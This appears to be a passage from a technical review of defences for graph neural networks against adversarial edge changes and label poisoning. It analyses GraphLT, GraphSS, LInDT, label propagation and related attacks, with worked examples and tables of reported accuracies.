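The correction cannot change a prediction if the classifier is confident enough in it. In this example, label 2 multiplies the odds of class 2 over class 1 by about 4.2 (0.721/0.170). If the classifier had given class 1 a probability of 0.85 and class 2 only 0.10, class 1 would still have been more likely.

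A label that agrees with the classifier reinforces its prediction. If the observed label had been 1, the classifier's first choice would have become much more certain, with resulting probabilities of about 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02. The method can repair a wrong prediction only if the noisy label contains information missing from the prediction.

### Warm-up, sampling and retraining

GraphLT and the later GraphSS build the same procedure around this rule:

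1. Train the classifier on the training graph with its noisy labels.
2. Compute class probabilities for the test nodes.
3. Count how often each predicted class goes with each noisy label on the training graph. This gives a warm-up matrix.
4. For the first rounds, sample a class for every test node using the warm-up matrix.
5. In later rounds, use a matrix counted from the test nodes' own sampled classes and noisy labels, and update it after each round.
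6. In GraphSS only, also retrain the classifier on the sampled classes, so that its probabilities change too.

The warm-up matrix is needed because the counts depend on the sampled classes, which in turn depend on the counts. With three classes and no counts, every fraction in the rule is 1/3, so the rule returns the classifier's probabilities unchanged.

The updates in step 5 can reinforce either agreement or disagreement with the noisy labels. If the sampled classes mostly agree with these labels, the diagonal counts grow and pull the remaining nodes towards their labels. If they mostly disagree, the method treats the disagreement as ordinary label noise and stops correcting it.

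Both methods are also limited to changes made after training, because they depend on the training graph. A poisoning attack would corrupt both the classifier and the warm-up matrix. Zhuang and Al Hasan acknowledge this limit and suggest that updating the noisy labels in each round might remedy it.

The best settings Zhuang and Al Hasan found for GraphSS were about 40 warm-up rounds out of 100 and 60 epochs of retraining. More retraining lowered accuracy. The computation per round grows roughly in proportion to the number of test nodes. On Cora, they measured 22.75 seconds for GraphSS and 9.39 seconds for GNN-Jaccard.

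Sampling can be slow to converge. In *Improving the Robustness of Artificial Neural Networks via Bayesian Approaches*, a doctoral thesis that covers both methods, Zhuang (2023) points out that each round changes the distribution only a little. GraphSS may therefore retrain its classifier on labels that are still wrong. LInDT is meant to reduce this problem by using information from each node's neighbours.

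### GraphLT has labels for the test nodes

Zhuang and Al Hasan tested GraphLT on seven graphs, with 40% of the nodes for training, 30% for validation and 30% for testing. They made noisy labels by replacing a set share of the true labels with random wrong ones. They did this for the test nodes as well as the training nodes, so GraphLT was given a label for every node it was supposed to classify, and most of those labels were correct.

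The effect is easy to see in an experiment without any edge perturbation, where only the share of correct labels varied:

| Correct labels supplied | Cora, GCN | Cora, GraphLT | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, GraphLT | Reddit, GCN | Reddit, GraphLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.30% | 77.74% | 66.47% | 76.78% | 92.91% | 85.15% |
| 80% | 82.78% | 88.81% | 67.97% | 85.99% | 93.53% | 92.23% |
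| 90% | 83.03% | 94.22% | 69.57% | 93.19% | 93.61% | 96.61% |
| 100% | 86.23% | 97.90% | 69.77% | 93.89% | 94.34% | 98.24% |

GraphLT is more accurate when the supplied labels are more accurate. When 70% of them were correct, it made the GCN less accurate on Cora and Reddit. Even with entirely correct labels, GraphLT scored below 100% on all three graphs, so copying the labels would have been more accurate.

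In the 90% row, GraphLT beat both the GCN and the supplied labels, so it can combine two imperfect sources into labels that are better than either. This is useful when a company has cheap, error-prone labels for all its users. The GCN was instead classifying nodes whose labels nobody has, which is a different task.

The second experiment added the careless users' random links described earlier. The supplied labels were 90% correct. KDD-1 and KDD-2 are citation graphs from a 2020 competition, with about 593,000 and 660,000 papers.

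| Dataset | GCN, before the links | GCN, after the links | After GraphLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD-1 | 35.92% | 28.89% | 72.46% |
| KDD-2 | 62.82% | 33.54% | 66.02% |
| Cora | 83.03% | 27.80% | 27.81% |
| Citeseer | 69.57% | 19.02% | 19.92% |
| Amazon Computers | 89.58% | 85.14% | 92.51% |
| Coauthor | 92.29% | 35.75% | 48.62% |
| Reddit | 93.61% | 78.45% | 87.31% |

On KDD-1, the repaired predictions were twice as accurate as the GCN's predictions on the unperturbed graph. Repairing edge damage alone could not produce that improvement, so most of the gain must come from the supplied labels. Copying those labels would have given about 90% accuracy on every graph, which GraphLT exceeded only on Amazon Computers.

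GraphLT's failure on Cora is harder to explain, since nine in ten papers had a correct label. Zhuang and Al Hasan suggest that a small training graph gives a weak warm-up matrix. But the random links affect only the validation and test graphs, so the warm-up matrix should be as good as in the first experiment, where GraphLT raised accuracy on Cora from 83.03% to 94.22%.

A more likely cause is that the links made the classifier put nearly every paper in the same class. With the links added, three different GNNs scored 27.80%, 27.91% and 27.92% on Cora, as we would expect if they all chose the same class almost every time. If they were also very confident, no noisy label could outweigh their predictions.

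The matrix updates would then make things worse. Suppose the method has put all of Cora's 812 test papers in class 1, and 120 of them carry label 2. The estimated chance of label 2 in class 1 is (1 + 120)/(7 + 812), or 0.148. Class 2 has no papers, so the prior alone sets its estimate at 1/7, or 0.143. Label 2 is no longer evidence for class 2, and the method can't recover.

### GraphSS lets the classifier supply the labels

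Zhuang concedes in the thesis that labelling test nodes may be impractical in a social network, because new users keep arriving and could be attacked before anyone labels them. GraphSS removes the need for people to label test nodes. They label only the training nodes, with 10% of the labels wrong, and the trained classifier generates the noisy labels for the test nodes.

The test for GraphSS was also different. Zhuang and Al Hasan used 40% of the nodes for testing, drew a random fifth of them as a subgraph, and attacked it with the method of Zügner and colleagues after training. They repeated this five times. These are the average accuracies for a GCN:

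| Dataset | Clean | Attacked | GNN-Jaccard | Pro-GNN | GraphSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.46% | 17.01% | 62.31% | 58.72% | 65.38% |
| Citeseer | 69.95% | 35.42% | 68.79% | 67.74% | 69.18% |
| Pubmed | 81.83% | 41.49% | 69.73% | 69.02% | 81.16% |
| Amazon Photo | 93.14% | 46.71% | 82.76% | 83.71% | 90.88% |
| Coauthor | 92.01% | 42.85% | 79.42% | 81.99% | 89.51% |

GraphSS has the highest accuracy under attack on all five graphs, far above that of one-batch adversarial training. Its lead over the best edge filter is 11.4 points on Pubmed and more than 7 on Amazon Photo and Coauthor. On Cora the lead is 3.1 points, close to the standard deviation of 2.6 points for GraphSS across subgraphs. On Citeseer the lead is 0.4 points, which is less than the standard deviation of 1.0.

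As in the adversarial training results, the attack changed features as well as edges. On Amazon Photo and Coauthor, it made 5 link changes and 50 feature changes. The attack halved the GCN's accuracy on Amazon Photo, where five links are less than a sixth of the average node's edges, so the feature changes probably caused much of the drop.

Zhuang and Al Hasan also tested GraphSS with parts switched off. When they kept the transition matrix fixed, accuracy did not improve, with or without retraining. Updating the matrix in each round produced most of the repair, and retraining added some more. A fixed matrix also gave no gain in a similar test of GraphLT on KDD-1.

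This is surprising, because the sampling rule doesn't require the matrix to change, and the worked example corrected a label with a fixed table of counts. A fixed matrix would have no effect if the classifier were so confident that no label could outweigh its prediction, or if the noisy labels agreed with its predictions.

### Using label transition as an alarm

GraphSS can also flag a graph that someone has altered. To do this, it runs the label transition once, without retraining the classifier. An attack presumably shows up as an unusual pattern of disagreement between the sampled classes and the noisy labels.

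To test the alarm, Zhuang and Al Hasan drew ten subgraphs from each dataset and attacked three. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random attacked subgraph ranks as more suspicious than a random clean one. Zhuang reports an AUC of 1.0 for the GCN on all five datasets. For two other networks, SGC (a GCN without the ReLU) and GraphSAGE (which combines neighbours in a different way), the AUC ranges from 0.9048 to 1.0.

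These figures are less precise than they look, because three attacked and seven clean subgraphs make only 21 pairs. An AUC of 0.9524 means that 20 pairs were in the right order, and 0.9048 means 19. The task was also easy, since attacks of this strength lowered the GCN's accuracy by 35 to 64 points in the repair experiment. An attack on a few chosen nodes would be much harder to detect.

The alarm would still need a threshold. AUC measures only the ranking, and an operator who checks a network daily, when attacks are rare, would need to know how often the alarm goes off without an attack.

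### Do the classifier's labels come from before or after the attack?

The GraphSS results depend on when the classifier generates the noisy labels for the test nodes. Labels generated before the attack are about as accurate as the clean classifier, while labels generated afterwards contain the errors that GraphSS is meant to repair. Neither Zhuang and Al Hasan's paper nor Zhuang's thesis specifies when the labels are generated.

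If the algorithm is read literally, the labels seem to come from the attacked graph, because the algorithm takes a single test graph as input and the classifier produces the probabilities and the noisy labels in the same step. The failure of the fixed matrix also fits this reading, since labels that only repeat the classifier's predictions would change nothing.

But the repair is then very hard to explain. On Pubmed, only about 41% of the noisy labels would have been correct, and each would be the class the classifier already rated most probable. In the worked example, such a label raised the probability of the classifier's first choice from 0.50 to 0.86. Repeating this over many rounds should raise the probabilities of wrong first choices, and retraining on the result should reinforce those errors rather than double the accuracy.

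Zhuang and Al Hasan (2022) themselves warn in *How Does Bayesian Noisy Self-Supervision Defend Graph Convolutional Networks?* that labels from a classifier are vulnerable to attack. They introduce GraphNS, which is nearly the same as GraphSS but uses human labels for the test nodes, 90% of them correct. Under an attack of the same strength, GraphNS raised a GCN's accuracy from 23.46% to 81.55% on Cora and from 57.06% to 91.62% on Pubmed. The Pubmed result is almost 10 points above the GCN's 81.93% accuracy without an attack, but close to the 90% accuracy of the supplied labels.

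GraphNS also shows how much the method depends on accurate labels when there is no attack. With half of the labels wrong, the method lowered a GCN's accuracy on Coauthor from 91.35% to 73.09%. Zhuang and Al Hasan conclude that the method can do harm when the supplied labels are much less accurate than the classifier. Labels generated after a severe attack would be no more accurate than the attacked classifier, so GraphSS should gain little from them.

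The GraphSS scores fit better with labels from before the attack. Such labels would be roughly as accurate as the GCN was on the clean graph, and the repaired GCN came within 2.5 points of that accuracy on every graph except Cora.

If so, the defender already had a prediction from the clean graph for every test node, and could have simply kept those predictions and ignored the altered graph. For a GCN, this simpler defence would have scored 81.46% on Cora, compared with 65.38% for GraphSS, and slightly more than GraphSS on the other four graphs. Like the memorised graphs that Gosch and colleagues discuss, it does nothing for a user who joins after the attack begins, and new users without labels were the reason for developing GraphSS.

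Neither reading easily explains another set of results. With SGC and GraphSAGE, GraphSS scored higher after the attack than the same networks had scored on the clean graph, on all three citation graphs:

| Dataset | SGC, clean | SGC, repaired | GraphSAGE, clean | GraphSAGE, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.21% | 88.51% | 84.50% | 89.29% |
| Citeseer | 69.65% | 70.78% | 72.58% | 73.43% |
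| Pubmed | 83.43% | 86.06% | 84.99% | 87.55% |

Chance could explain the small differences on Citeseer. A Cora subgraph has only about 217 nodes, so 5 percentage points there is about 11 nodes, but a Pubmed subgraph has nearly 1,600. Retraining may also have reduced the effect of some errors in the training labels, which would improve the classifier even without an attack.

The comparison may be uneven. GNN-Jaccard, which has no noisy labels for the test nodes, also scored higher on attacked Cora (84.35%) than SGC did on the clean graph, so the clean and repaired figures may come from differently trained networks or from different nodes. Running GraphSS on the clean graph would give a fairer baseline, because it would separate any general improvement in the classifier from the repair of damage.

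Zhuang and Al Hasan's published code should show when the classifier generates the labels, but the accuracy of those labels on the attacked nodes would be even more informative. An accuracy close to 17% on Cora would mean that GraphSS's repair draws on a source of information that the sampling rule doesn't explain, whereas one close to 81% would mean that most of the repair was already in the labels before sampling began.

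## How does label propagation from neighbours defend a classifier?

GraphLT and GraphSS use a node's own noisy label to correct its prediction, which does little when the classifier is very confident. Label propagation uses the labels of the node's neighbours instead. The idea is older than GNNs. Zhu and Ghahramani proposed it in 2002 for data with few known labels, and in 2004 Zhou and colleagues published the version that graph researchers commonly use.

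### The propagation rule

Zhou and colleagues' method repeats one update until the scores settle:

F ← βSF + (1 − β)Y

Y has a row for each node and a column for each class. A node with a known label has a 1 in the column of its class, and all other entries are zero. F holds the current scores. It has the same shape as Y and starts equal to it. S is D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), the GCN's normalised matrix without self-loops, so a neighbour j passes its score to node i with a weight of 1/√(d_i d_j). The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count relative to the node's own starting label. At the end, each node gets the class with its highest score. The method uses no features and has no weights to train.

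With only two classes, a single column is enough, with +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Suppose papers 2 and 3 belong to class A and share an edge. Papers 1 and 5 are unlabelled, and paper 1 has edges to papers 2, 3 and 5. An attacker has added an edge from paper 1 to paper 4, which belongs to class B and has no other edges. With β at 0.8, the first round gives paper 1 a score of 0.8 × (1/√8 + 1/√8 − 1/√4), or 0.17.

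| Paper | Known class | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2 and 3 | A | 1 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 4 | B | −1 | −0.20 | −0.13 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| 5 | None | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Paper 1 ends up in class A despite the false edge, and so does paper 5, which has no labelled neighbour. Without the false edge, paper 1's score would have settled at 0.51. A second false edge of the same kind would lower it to 0.06, and a third would put the paper in class B.

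The final scores can also be calculated exactly as F = (1 − β)(I − βS)^(−1)Y, but inverting such a matrix takes a lot of computation on a large graph. In Zhu and Ghahramani's version, known labels stay fixed and each unlabelled node's score converges to a weighted average of its neighbours' scores. In Zhou and colleagues' version, a node's neighbours can override its known label, which is useful if some of the labels are wrong.

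### Why neighbours might outvote an attacker

A GCN can change its prediction after one added edge if the new neighbour has extreme features. Label propagation removes this weakness because a labelled neighbour starts with a score of 1 for its class, however unusual its features are. The attacker therefore has to add enough edges to outweigh the genuine neighbours.

Label propagation works only if neighbours mostly share a class and mostly have correct labels. On Cora, 81% of edges join papers of the same class. If the current labels are 80% accurate, about 65% of a paper's neighbours are labelled with its true class. With three independent neighbours, at least two have that label 72% of the time. If the labels are only 40% accurate, this falls to 25%, and propagation mostly spreads errors.

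Even the 72% is below the labels' 80% accuracy. Replacing every label with a vote of three neighbours could therefore reduce accuracy on a clean graph, so it makes sense to replace only doubtful labels.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, combined GNNs with label propagation. They put a GNN's class probabilities in the empty rows of Y, kept the known labels in the other rows, and ran Zhou and colleagues' rule. Their main tests used artificial graphs, for which they could calculate a node's most likely class after any edge change. All the GNNs they tested often kept their old prediction even after the edges had changed so much that another class was more likely, which the researchers call over-robustness. Adding label propagation reduced over-robustness significantly without lowering accuracy or robustness to real attacks. The attacker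 could change edges after training, but not the known labels.

### How LInDT decides which labels to replace

LInDT combines the label transition of GraphSS with votes from neighbours. Zhuang and Al Hasan designed it to converge faster than GraphSS. It works as follows:

1. Train a GCN on the clean training graph, with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong. Use it to produce class probabilities and a noisy label for each test node.
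2. In each round, combine a node's probabilities with the label transition matrix and take the most likely class.
3. Mark this label as uncertain if it differs from the node's label in the previous round or from its noisy label.
4. Replace an uncertain label with one taken from the node's direct neighbours.
5. After going through all the test nodes, update the transition matrix and its prior. In every tenth round, also retrain the GCN on the current labels.

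The first 40 rounds use the warm-up matrix, and the whole process takes between 80 and 200 rounds, depending on the dataset. Labels can spread beyond one edge because a node that changes its label can affect its neighbours' votes in later rounds.

LInDT treats a label as uncertain if it differs from the noisy label, even if its probability is 99%. A wrong label that stays the same and matches the noisy label counts as certain, so LInDT does not change it.

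Zhuang and Al Hasan tried three ways of choosing the replacement. In their example, a node has six neighbours. Three are red, with degrees 3, 2 and 2. Two are yellow, both with degree 2, and one is blue, with degree 1.

| Sampler | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws a class according to its share of the neighbours | Red with probability 3/6, yellow 2/6, blue 1/6 |
| Majority | Takes the most common class | Red, by 3 to 2 to 1 |
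| Degree-weighted | Adds up the neighbours' degrees in each class and takes the largest total | Red, by 7 to 4 to 1 |

If one of the yellow neighbours had a degree of 6, the degree-weighted sampler would choose yellow by 8 to 7, while the majority sampler would still choose red.

### A prior that follows the class sizes

LInDT also changes the Dirichlet prior. GraphSS uses a symmetric prior, in which every parameter α stays at 1. LInDT uses an asymmetric one, with a separate value for each class k, and updates it in every round t:

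α_k(t) = α_k(t−1) × N_k(t) / N_k(t−1)

N_k is the number of test nodes that currently have class k. Multiplying the updates together gives α_k(t) = α_k(0) × N_k(t) / N_k(0), so the prior for each class changes in proportion to the size of the class. If a class grows from 200 papers to 300, an α of 1 becomes 1.5.

The prior is meant to make labels more likely to move to growing classes. That helps if the growth corrects an error, but if an attack has pushed many nodes into one class, the prior also favours that class. If a class loses all its nodes, its α becomes zero and the next update divides by zero unless the code prevents it.

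The method adds α to real counts that are often in the hundreds, so the effect should usually be small. In most of Zhuang and Al Hasan's tests under attack or random links, updating the prior added 1 or 2 percentage points. Citeseer was the exception, with gains of 12 points under attack and 25 under random links.

### Two conjectures about convergence

Zhuang and Al Hasan conjecture that LInDT's labels stop changing after enough rounds, and that this takes fewer rounds with neighbours' votes than with Gibbs sampling alone. They consider the first conjecture difficult to prove because the class probabilities and the transition matrix both change as the method runs. Their argument for the second relies on homophily.

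Zhuang and Al Hasan compared the majority sampler with Gibbs sampling in runs with random links on all five datasets, tracking validation accuracy and the share of uncertain labels. Both methods settled, but the majority sampler settled sooner and fluctuated less. Zhuang and Al Hasan point out that settled labels can still be wrong.

### Results under attack and under random links

For these tests, Zhuang and Al Hasan used 10% of the nodes for training, 20% for validation and 70% for testing. The deliberate attack followed Zügner and colleagues' method and took place after training, with 2 edge changes and 20 feature changes per victim. On Amazon Photo and Coauthor, they first thinned out the graph and chose victims with fewer than ten edges. The random-link test is the one with careless users described earlier. The accuracies below are for victim nodes only:

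| Test | Undefended GCN | GraphSS | Updated prior only | Random sampler | Majority | Degree-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, Cora | 33.86% | 38.10% | 39.68% | 76.72% | 78.84% | 80.95% |
| Attack, Citeseer | 4.31% | 54.31% | 66.38% | 69.84% | 71.98% | 70.26% |
| Attack, Pubmed | 23.55% | 83.04% | 85.13% | 85.70% | 85.87% | 85.51% |
| Attack, Amazon Photo | 77.17% | 81.50% | 82.61% | 84.78% | 84.78% | 84.79% |
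| Attack, Coauthor | 58.69% | 74.52% | 76.39% | 80.28% | 80.31% | 79.53% |
| Random links, Cora | 48.95% | 82.61% | 83.68% | 84.74% | 84.21% | 83.63% |
| Random links, Citeseer | 45.92% | 31.33% | 56.22% | 71.24% | 66.95% | 65.32% |
| Random links, Pubmed | 25.13% | 81.33% | 82.45% | 83.54% | 83.64% | 83.52% |
| Random links, Amazon Photo | 81.25% | 83.56% | 84.68% | 91.91% | 91.93% | 91.93% |
| Random links, Coauthor | 38.63% | 88.42% | 89.66% | 90.58% | 90.59% | 90.62% |

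The attack on Cora gives by far the strongest evidence for using neighbours, whose votes raised accuracy from about 40% to about 80%. GraphSS probably failed there because the attacked classifier made its wrong predictions with very high confidence (its average uncertainty was 1.43%), so a noisy label could hardly change them, whereas LInDT can overrule a prediction regardless of its confidence.

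On the other four graphs, the best sampler scored 0.7 to 5.6 points higher under attack than updating the prior alone. Neighbours also contributed little to the rise from 48.95% to 84.74% on Cora under random links, since label transition and the updated prior had already reached 83.68%.

Some differences between samplers are tiny. The percentages for attacked Cora match whole numbers of papers out of 189, which is a tenth of the test set. If there were 189 victims, the degree-weighted sampler classified 153 correctly and the majority sampler 149. On that assumption, the random sampler beat the majority sampler on Cora by one paper under random links.

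If only a tenth of the test papers were victims, most of a victim's genuine neighbours were probably not attacked and still had reliable labels. An attack spread over whole neighbourhoods would be a harder test. This attack also mostly changed the victims' features, which a vote among neighbours ignores.

Both methods had trouble with Citeseer under random links. GraphSS lowered the accuracy, while LInDT raised it but left the predictions about as uncertain as before. Zhuang and Al Hasan found that the GCN missed one of Citeseer's six classes even before they added any links, and LInDT can't bring back a class that the classifier never predicts.

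### Could the noisy labels alone explain the recovery?

As with GraphSS, it matters whether the noisy labels were produced before or after the attack. If they come from the attacked graph, a wrong prediction starts out equal to its own noisy label. The method then treats that prediction as certain and doesn't use the neighbours' labels to correct it, unless the transition matrix or retraining changes the prediction. This would make the large recovery on Cora hard to explain.

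Labels from before the attack would mark only the nodes whose predictions the attack had changed, and their neighbours could then correct them. Zhuang and Al Hasan's problem statement supports this reading, because it describes generating the labels before perturbing the test graph, but their algorithm is as ambiguous as GraphSS's.

If the labels were predicted before the attack, keeping them would have worked about as well as LInDT, and the same is true of GraphSS. The GCN scored 79.64% on Cora's clean test graph, while LInDT's three samplers scored between 76.72% and 80.95% on the attacked victims. A fair test would use nodes that join after the attack, because they have no earlier predictions to keep.

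### Rival methods and running time

Zhuang and Al Hasan compared LInDT with eight rivals, but only under random links. These are the results for five of the methods on the citation graphs, with running times in seconds:

| Method | Cora | Time | Citeseer | Time | Pubmed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-Jaccard | 66.32% | 2.8 | 56.65% | 2.3 | 60.68% | 3.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 52.63% | 174.8 | 36.18% | 294.9 | 50.11% | 2,135.7 |
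| RGCN | 62.63% | 5.0 | 62.23% | 5.2 | 83.20% | 27.7 |
| MC Dropout | 80.53% | 2.4 | 64.81% | 2.7 | 79.51% | 2.0 |
| LInDT, average of three samplers | 84.19% | 29.4 | 67.84% | 70.7 | 83.57% | 158.3 |

RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. MC Dropout runs an ordinary network several times with random parts switched off and averages the predictions. Although MC Dropout is not designed for altered graphs, it comes within about 4 points of LInDT in a small fraction of the time. The GCN must therefore have kept much of the useful information despite the random links, and repairing its predictions may often take less computation than LInDT uses.

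Zhuang and Al Hasan list three limits of LInDT. It can't handle poisoning because it depends on accurate class probabilities from the trained classifier. It also can't recover missing classes, and its samplers may not help when most links and features are gone.

### Poisoned labels

Label propagation also gives attackers a new target, the known labels. In the worked example, the attacker needed three false edges to move paper 1 to class B. If the attacker instead changes paper 2's known label to B and leaves the first false edge in place, paper 1's score settles at −0.19, and both paper 1 and paper 5 move to class B. One wrong label can move both papers because it affects every node its score reaches.

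Finding the most damaging labels is fairly easy, because the exact formula gives each label's influence before anyone trains a model. *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation* (Liu, Huang and Yi, 2022) describes an attack that exploits this. The attack propagates the known labels to guess the missing ones, then computes which known labels would most disturb the propagated result if changed. It switches those labels to the largest class, up to the budget. Two passes are usually enough. The victim then trains a GNN on the altered labels.

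The attack doesn't use the GNN's weights, but on four graphs it was about as damaging as LafAK, an earlier attack that uses an approximation of the whole GCN. Liu and colleagues also found that an attacker can choose which labels to change using only similarities between the nodes' features, without the edges. APPNP was the most robust of the networks they tested, possibly because it gathers information from a larger neighbourhood, so a few wrong labels have less effect.

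This result suggests that spreading information widely can help against wrong labels as long as most labels are right. But the attack directly threatens any defence that starts from known labels and trusts them, including the combination that Gosch, Sturm and colleagues tested. LInDT is also exposed through its classifier and its warm-up matrix.

### Forged neighbours

An attacker who can't change labels can add fake nodes. *Node Injection Attack Based on Label Propagation Against Graph Neural Network* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the propagation rule to decide where to link them. The attack tries to move each victim into the class that the classifier ranks second, since this needs the smallest change. It then links each fake node to a group of suitable victims and gives it features typical of the wrong class.

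If a victim has d_i edges before the attack and the fake node has d_u edges, the fake node adds this amount to the victim's score for the wrong class:

β / √((d_i + 1) d_u)

Leaving out β, which is the same in every case, gives these weights:

| Edges of the fake node | Victim with 3 edges | Victim with 35 edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

After the attack, a genuine neighbour with four edges has a weight of 0.25 for the first victim, so a fake node with a single edge counts for twice as much. Linking a fake node to more victims weakens its effect on each of them. But neighbouring victims can reinforce one another, because they often share the same second-ranked class. With a GCN, an average of 69% of a node's neighbours shared its second-ranked class on Cora, and 81% did on Pubmed. Zhu and colleagues report that their attack did more damage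 to several GNNs than earlier node-adding attacks did. They aimed it at ordinary GNNs, so it is unknown how well LInDT would withstand it.

LInDT's degree-weighted sampler reverses the effect of the fake node's degree. A fake account with 100 links adds 100 to the total for its class, while four genuine neighbours with five links each add only 20 between them. One such account could therefore decide the label of every uncertain node it is linked to, whereas the majority sampler would give it one vote out of five.

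The random-link test contains hubs of this size, but on Cora the degree-weighted sampler did only slightly worse there than the majority sampler, at 83.63% compared with 84.21%. This is weak evidence that the degree-weighted sampler can withstand hubs, because these hubs were not designed to spread a particular class and the updated prior alone had already recovered nearly all the accuracy. An attacker who knew about the sampler could build a hub whose predicted class is wrong for most of its neighbours. Until someone tests such an attack, the majority sampler seems safer.

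### Using neighbours to find unreliable labels

Neighbours can also help identify unreliable labels. Wang and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Robust Graph Contrastive Learning*, group the nodes by their features, propagate the resulting pseudo-labels, and measure how well each node's pseudo-label agrees with the propagated one. Training then relies on the nodes with the best agreement. This gives a graded score instead of LInDT's yes-or-no test, but they designed the method for wrong labels and noisy features rather than false edges.

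A newer method, CoLAT, uses disagreement with neighbours to guide adversarial training against poisoned labels. Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, train a separate network to produce similar representations for neighbours with the same label and dissimilar ones for neighbours with different labels. Each edge then gets a penalty:

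- 1 − c if the two labels match
- max(0, c − γ) if they differ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the two representations and γ is a fixed margin. If c is 0.9 and γ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for matching labels and 0.4 for different ones. CoLAT averages the penalties over each labelled node's edges and selects the nodes with the highest averages. It gives each one the label that most increases the classifier's error, trains on the result, and repeats.

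Bissessur and colleagues report that CoLAT beats existing defences on several datasets and incidentally corrects some of the poisoned labels. With many classes, though, the label with the highest error will seldom be the true one. Most of the benefit probably comes from making the classifier depend less on suspicious labels. The attacks in their tests change homophily very little, so disagreement with neighbours may be a weak sign of poisoning. CoLAT also relies on the edges being correct, so an attacker who can forge them could make a poisoned label look normal.

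*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage from any single label by dividing the labels among many separate GNNs, which then vote. A poisoned label can corrupt only one of the GNNs, which makes certificates possible. But each GNN has very few labels to learn from. With 80 GNNs on Cora-ML, each had about 10 labels for seven classes, and the vote was right for only about 40% of nodes, compared with 78.77% for a single GCN trained on all the labels.

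The ST-GPA method uses label propagation to add training labels within each group. It propagates the group's few known labels and keeps the highest-scoring nodes of each class as pseudo-labels. A GNN trains on these and adds its own most confident predictions, and a final GNN trains on the enlarged set. This raised the accuracy of the vote to around 80%. Propagating first worked better than starting with a GNN, probably because propagation doesn't have to learn anything from the 10 labels.

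The groups must stay separate throughout, or a poisoned label could spread from one voter to another. Gosch and colleagues also rely on homophily to produce good pseudo-labels, and they acknowledge that graphs whose edges mostly join different classes would need another way to generate these labels.

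## Why do these defences weaken on sparse graphs?

Most of the defences described so far need a node's genuine neighbours to outweigh the false ones. Suppose there are two classes, a node takes the majority class indicated by its neighbours, and each genuine neighbour independently indicates the true class with probability 0.8. A node with only three neighbours gets the right class if at least two of them are right, which happens with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896. If an attacker adds two neighbours that always indicate the wrong class, all three genuine neighbours have to be right, and the probability falls to 0.8³ = 0.512.

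| Degree | No attack | Two wrong neighbours added | Half the degree added (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.512 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.737 | 0.737 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.914 | 0.738 |
| 31 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.790 |

On average, the right neighbours outnumber the wrong ones by 0.6 times the degree, which is 1.8 neighbours at degree 3 and 18.6 at degree 31. Two false edges are therefore enough to cancel the lead at degree 3, but they barely reduce it at degree 31. In the last column, where ties are broken at random, the attacker's budget grows with the degree, and most of the advantage of having many neighbours disappears. How much weaker the defences appear on sparse graphs therefore depends a lot on how an experiment sets the attacker's budget.

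Random loss of edges is also worse for nodes that have few edges. If 90% of edges are removed at random, a node of degree 3 loses all of its edges with probability 0.9³, or 0.73, compared with 0.04 for a node of degree 30. If nodes left without neighbours guess their labels, the vote is right about 58% of the time at degree 3 and 85% at degree 30.

The independence assumption makes large neighbourhoods seem more reliable than they are. Papers that cite one another share subjects and wording, and the same classifier labels them all, so neighbours' labels tend to be wrong together. If all of a node's neighbours were always right or wrong together, thirty would be no more reliable than one. The calculation also leaves out the node's own features, which can settle a close vote, and uses 0.8 for every node, although a paper on the border between two fields may have mostly misleading neighbours.

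A GCN gives more weight to neighbours that have few edges. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that successful attacks usually link the target to nodes of another class that have below-average degrees and confident predictions. Sparse graphs have many such nodes. *DeepInsight* (2021) found that Nettack tends to choose low-degree nodes on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. On a network of political blogs, where the average degree is about 27, suitable nodes are harder to find, and Nettack tended instead to increase the number of neighbours that the target shares with other nodes. An attacker on a sparse graph therefore has fewer genuine neighbours to outweigh and can add false ones that carry more weight.

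### Which defences suffer, and how

Having few edges can harm a defence in several ways, and they don't all affect the same methods.

| Effect of having few edges | Defences most exposed to it |
|---|---|
| Too few neighbours to outvote an error | Label propagation, LInDT's samplers |
| A fixed budget is large relative to the node's degree | Adversarial training, GNNGuard's weighting |
| A few mistaken deletions isolate the node | GNN-Jaccard, GNNGuard's deletion step, removal of suspicious nodes |
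| The prediction rests on the node's own features | Edge filters after heavy pruning, models trained to rely less on edges |

The shortage of votes is why He and colleagues criticise LInDT as less effective on sparsely connected graphs. Their own method, TraTopo, predicts additional links for nodes that have few.

A fixed budget is a problem for any method that leaves false edges in the graph and relies on genuine ones to outweigh them. GNNGuard can shift weight from a suspicious neighbour to better ones only if the node has better ones. Adversarial training may also teach the model wrong labels for low-degree nodes, because the training attack can replace their entire neighbourhoods.

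This doesn't apply directly to attacks on a whole graph, where the budget is usually a percentage of all edges, so the attacker can make more changes per node on a denser graph. A 5% budget is 264 changes on Cora, about one for every ten nodes. On Amazon Photo it would be about 6,200, or roughly eight for every ten nodes.

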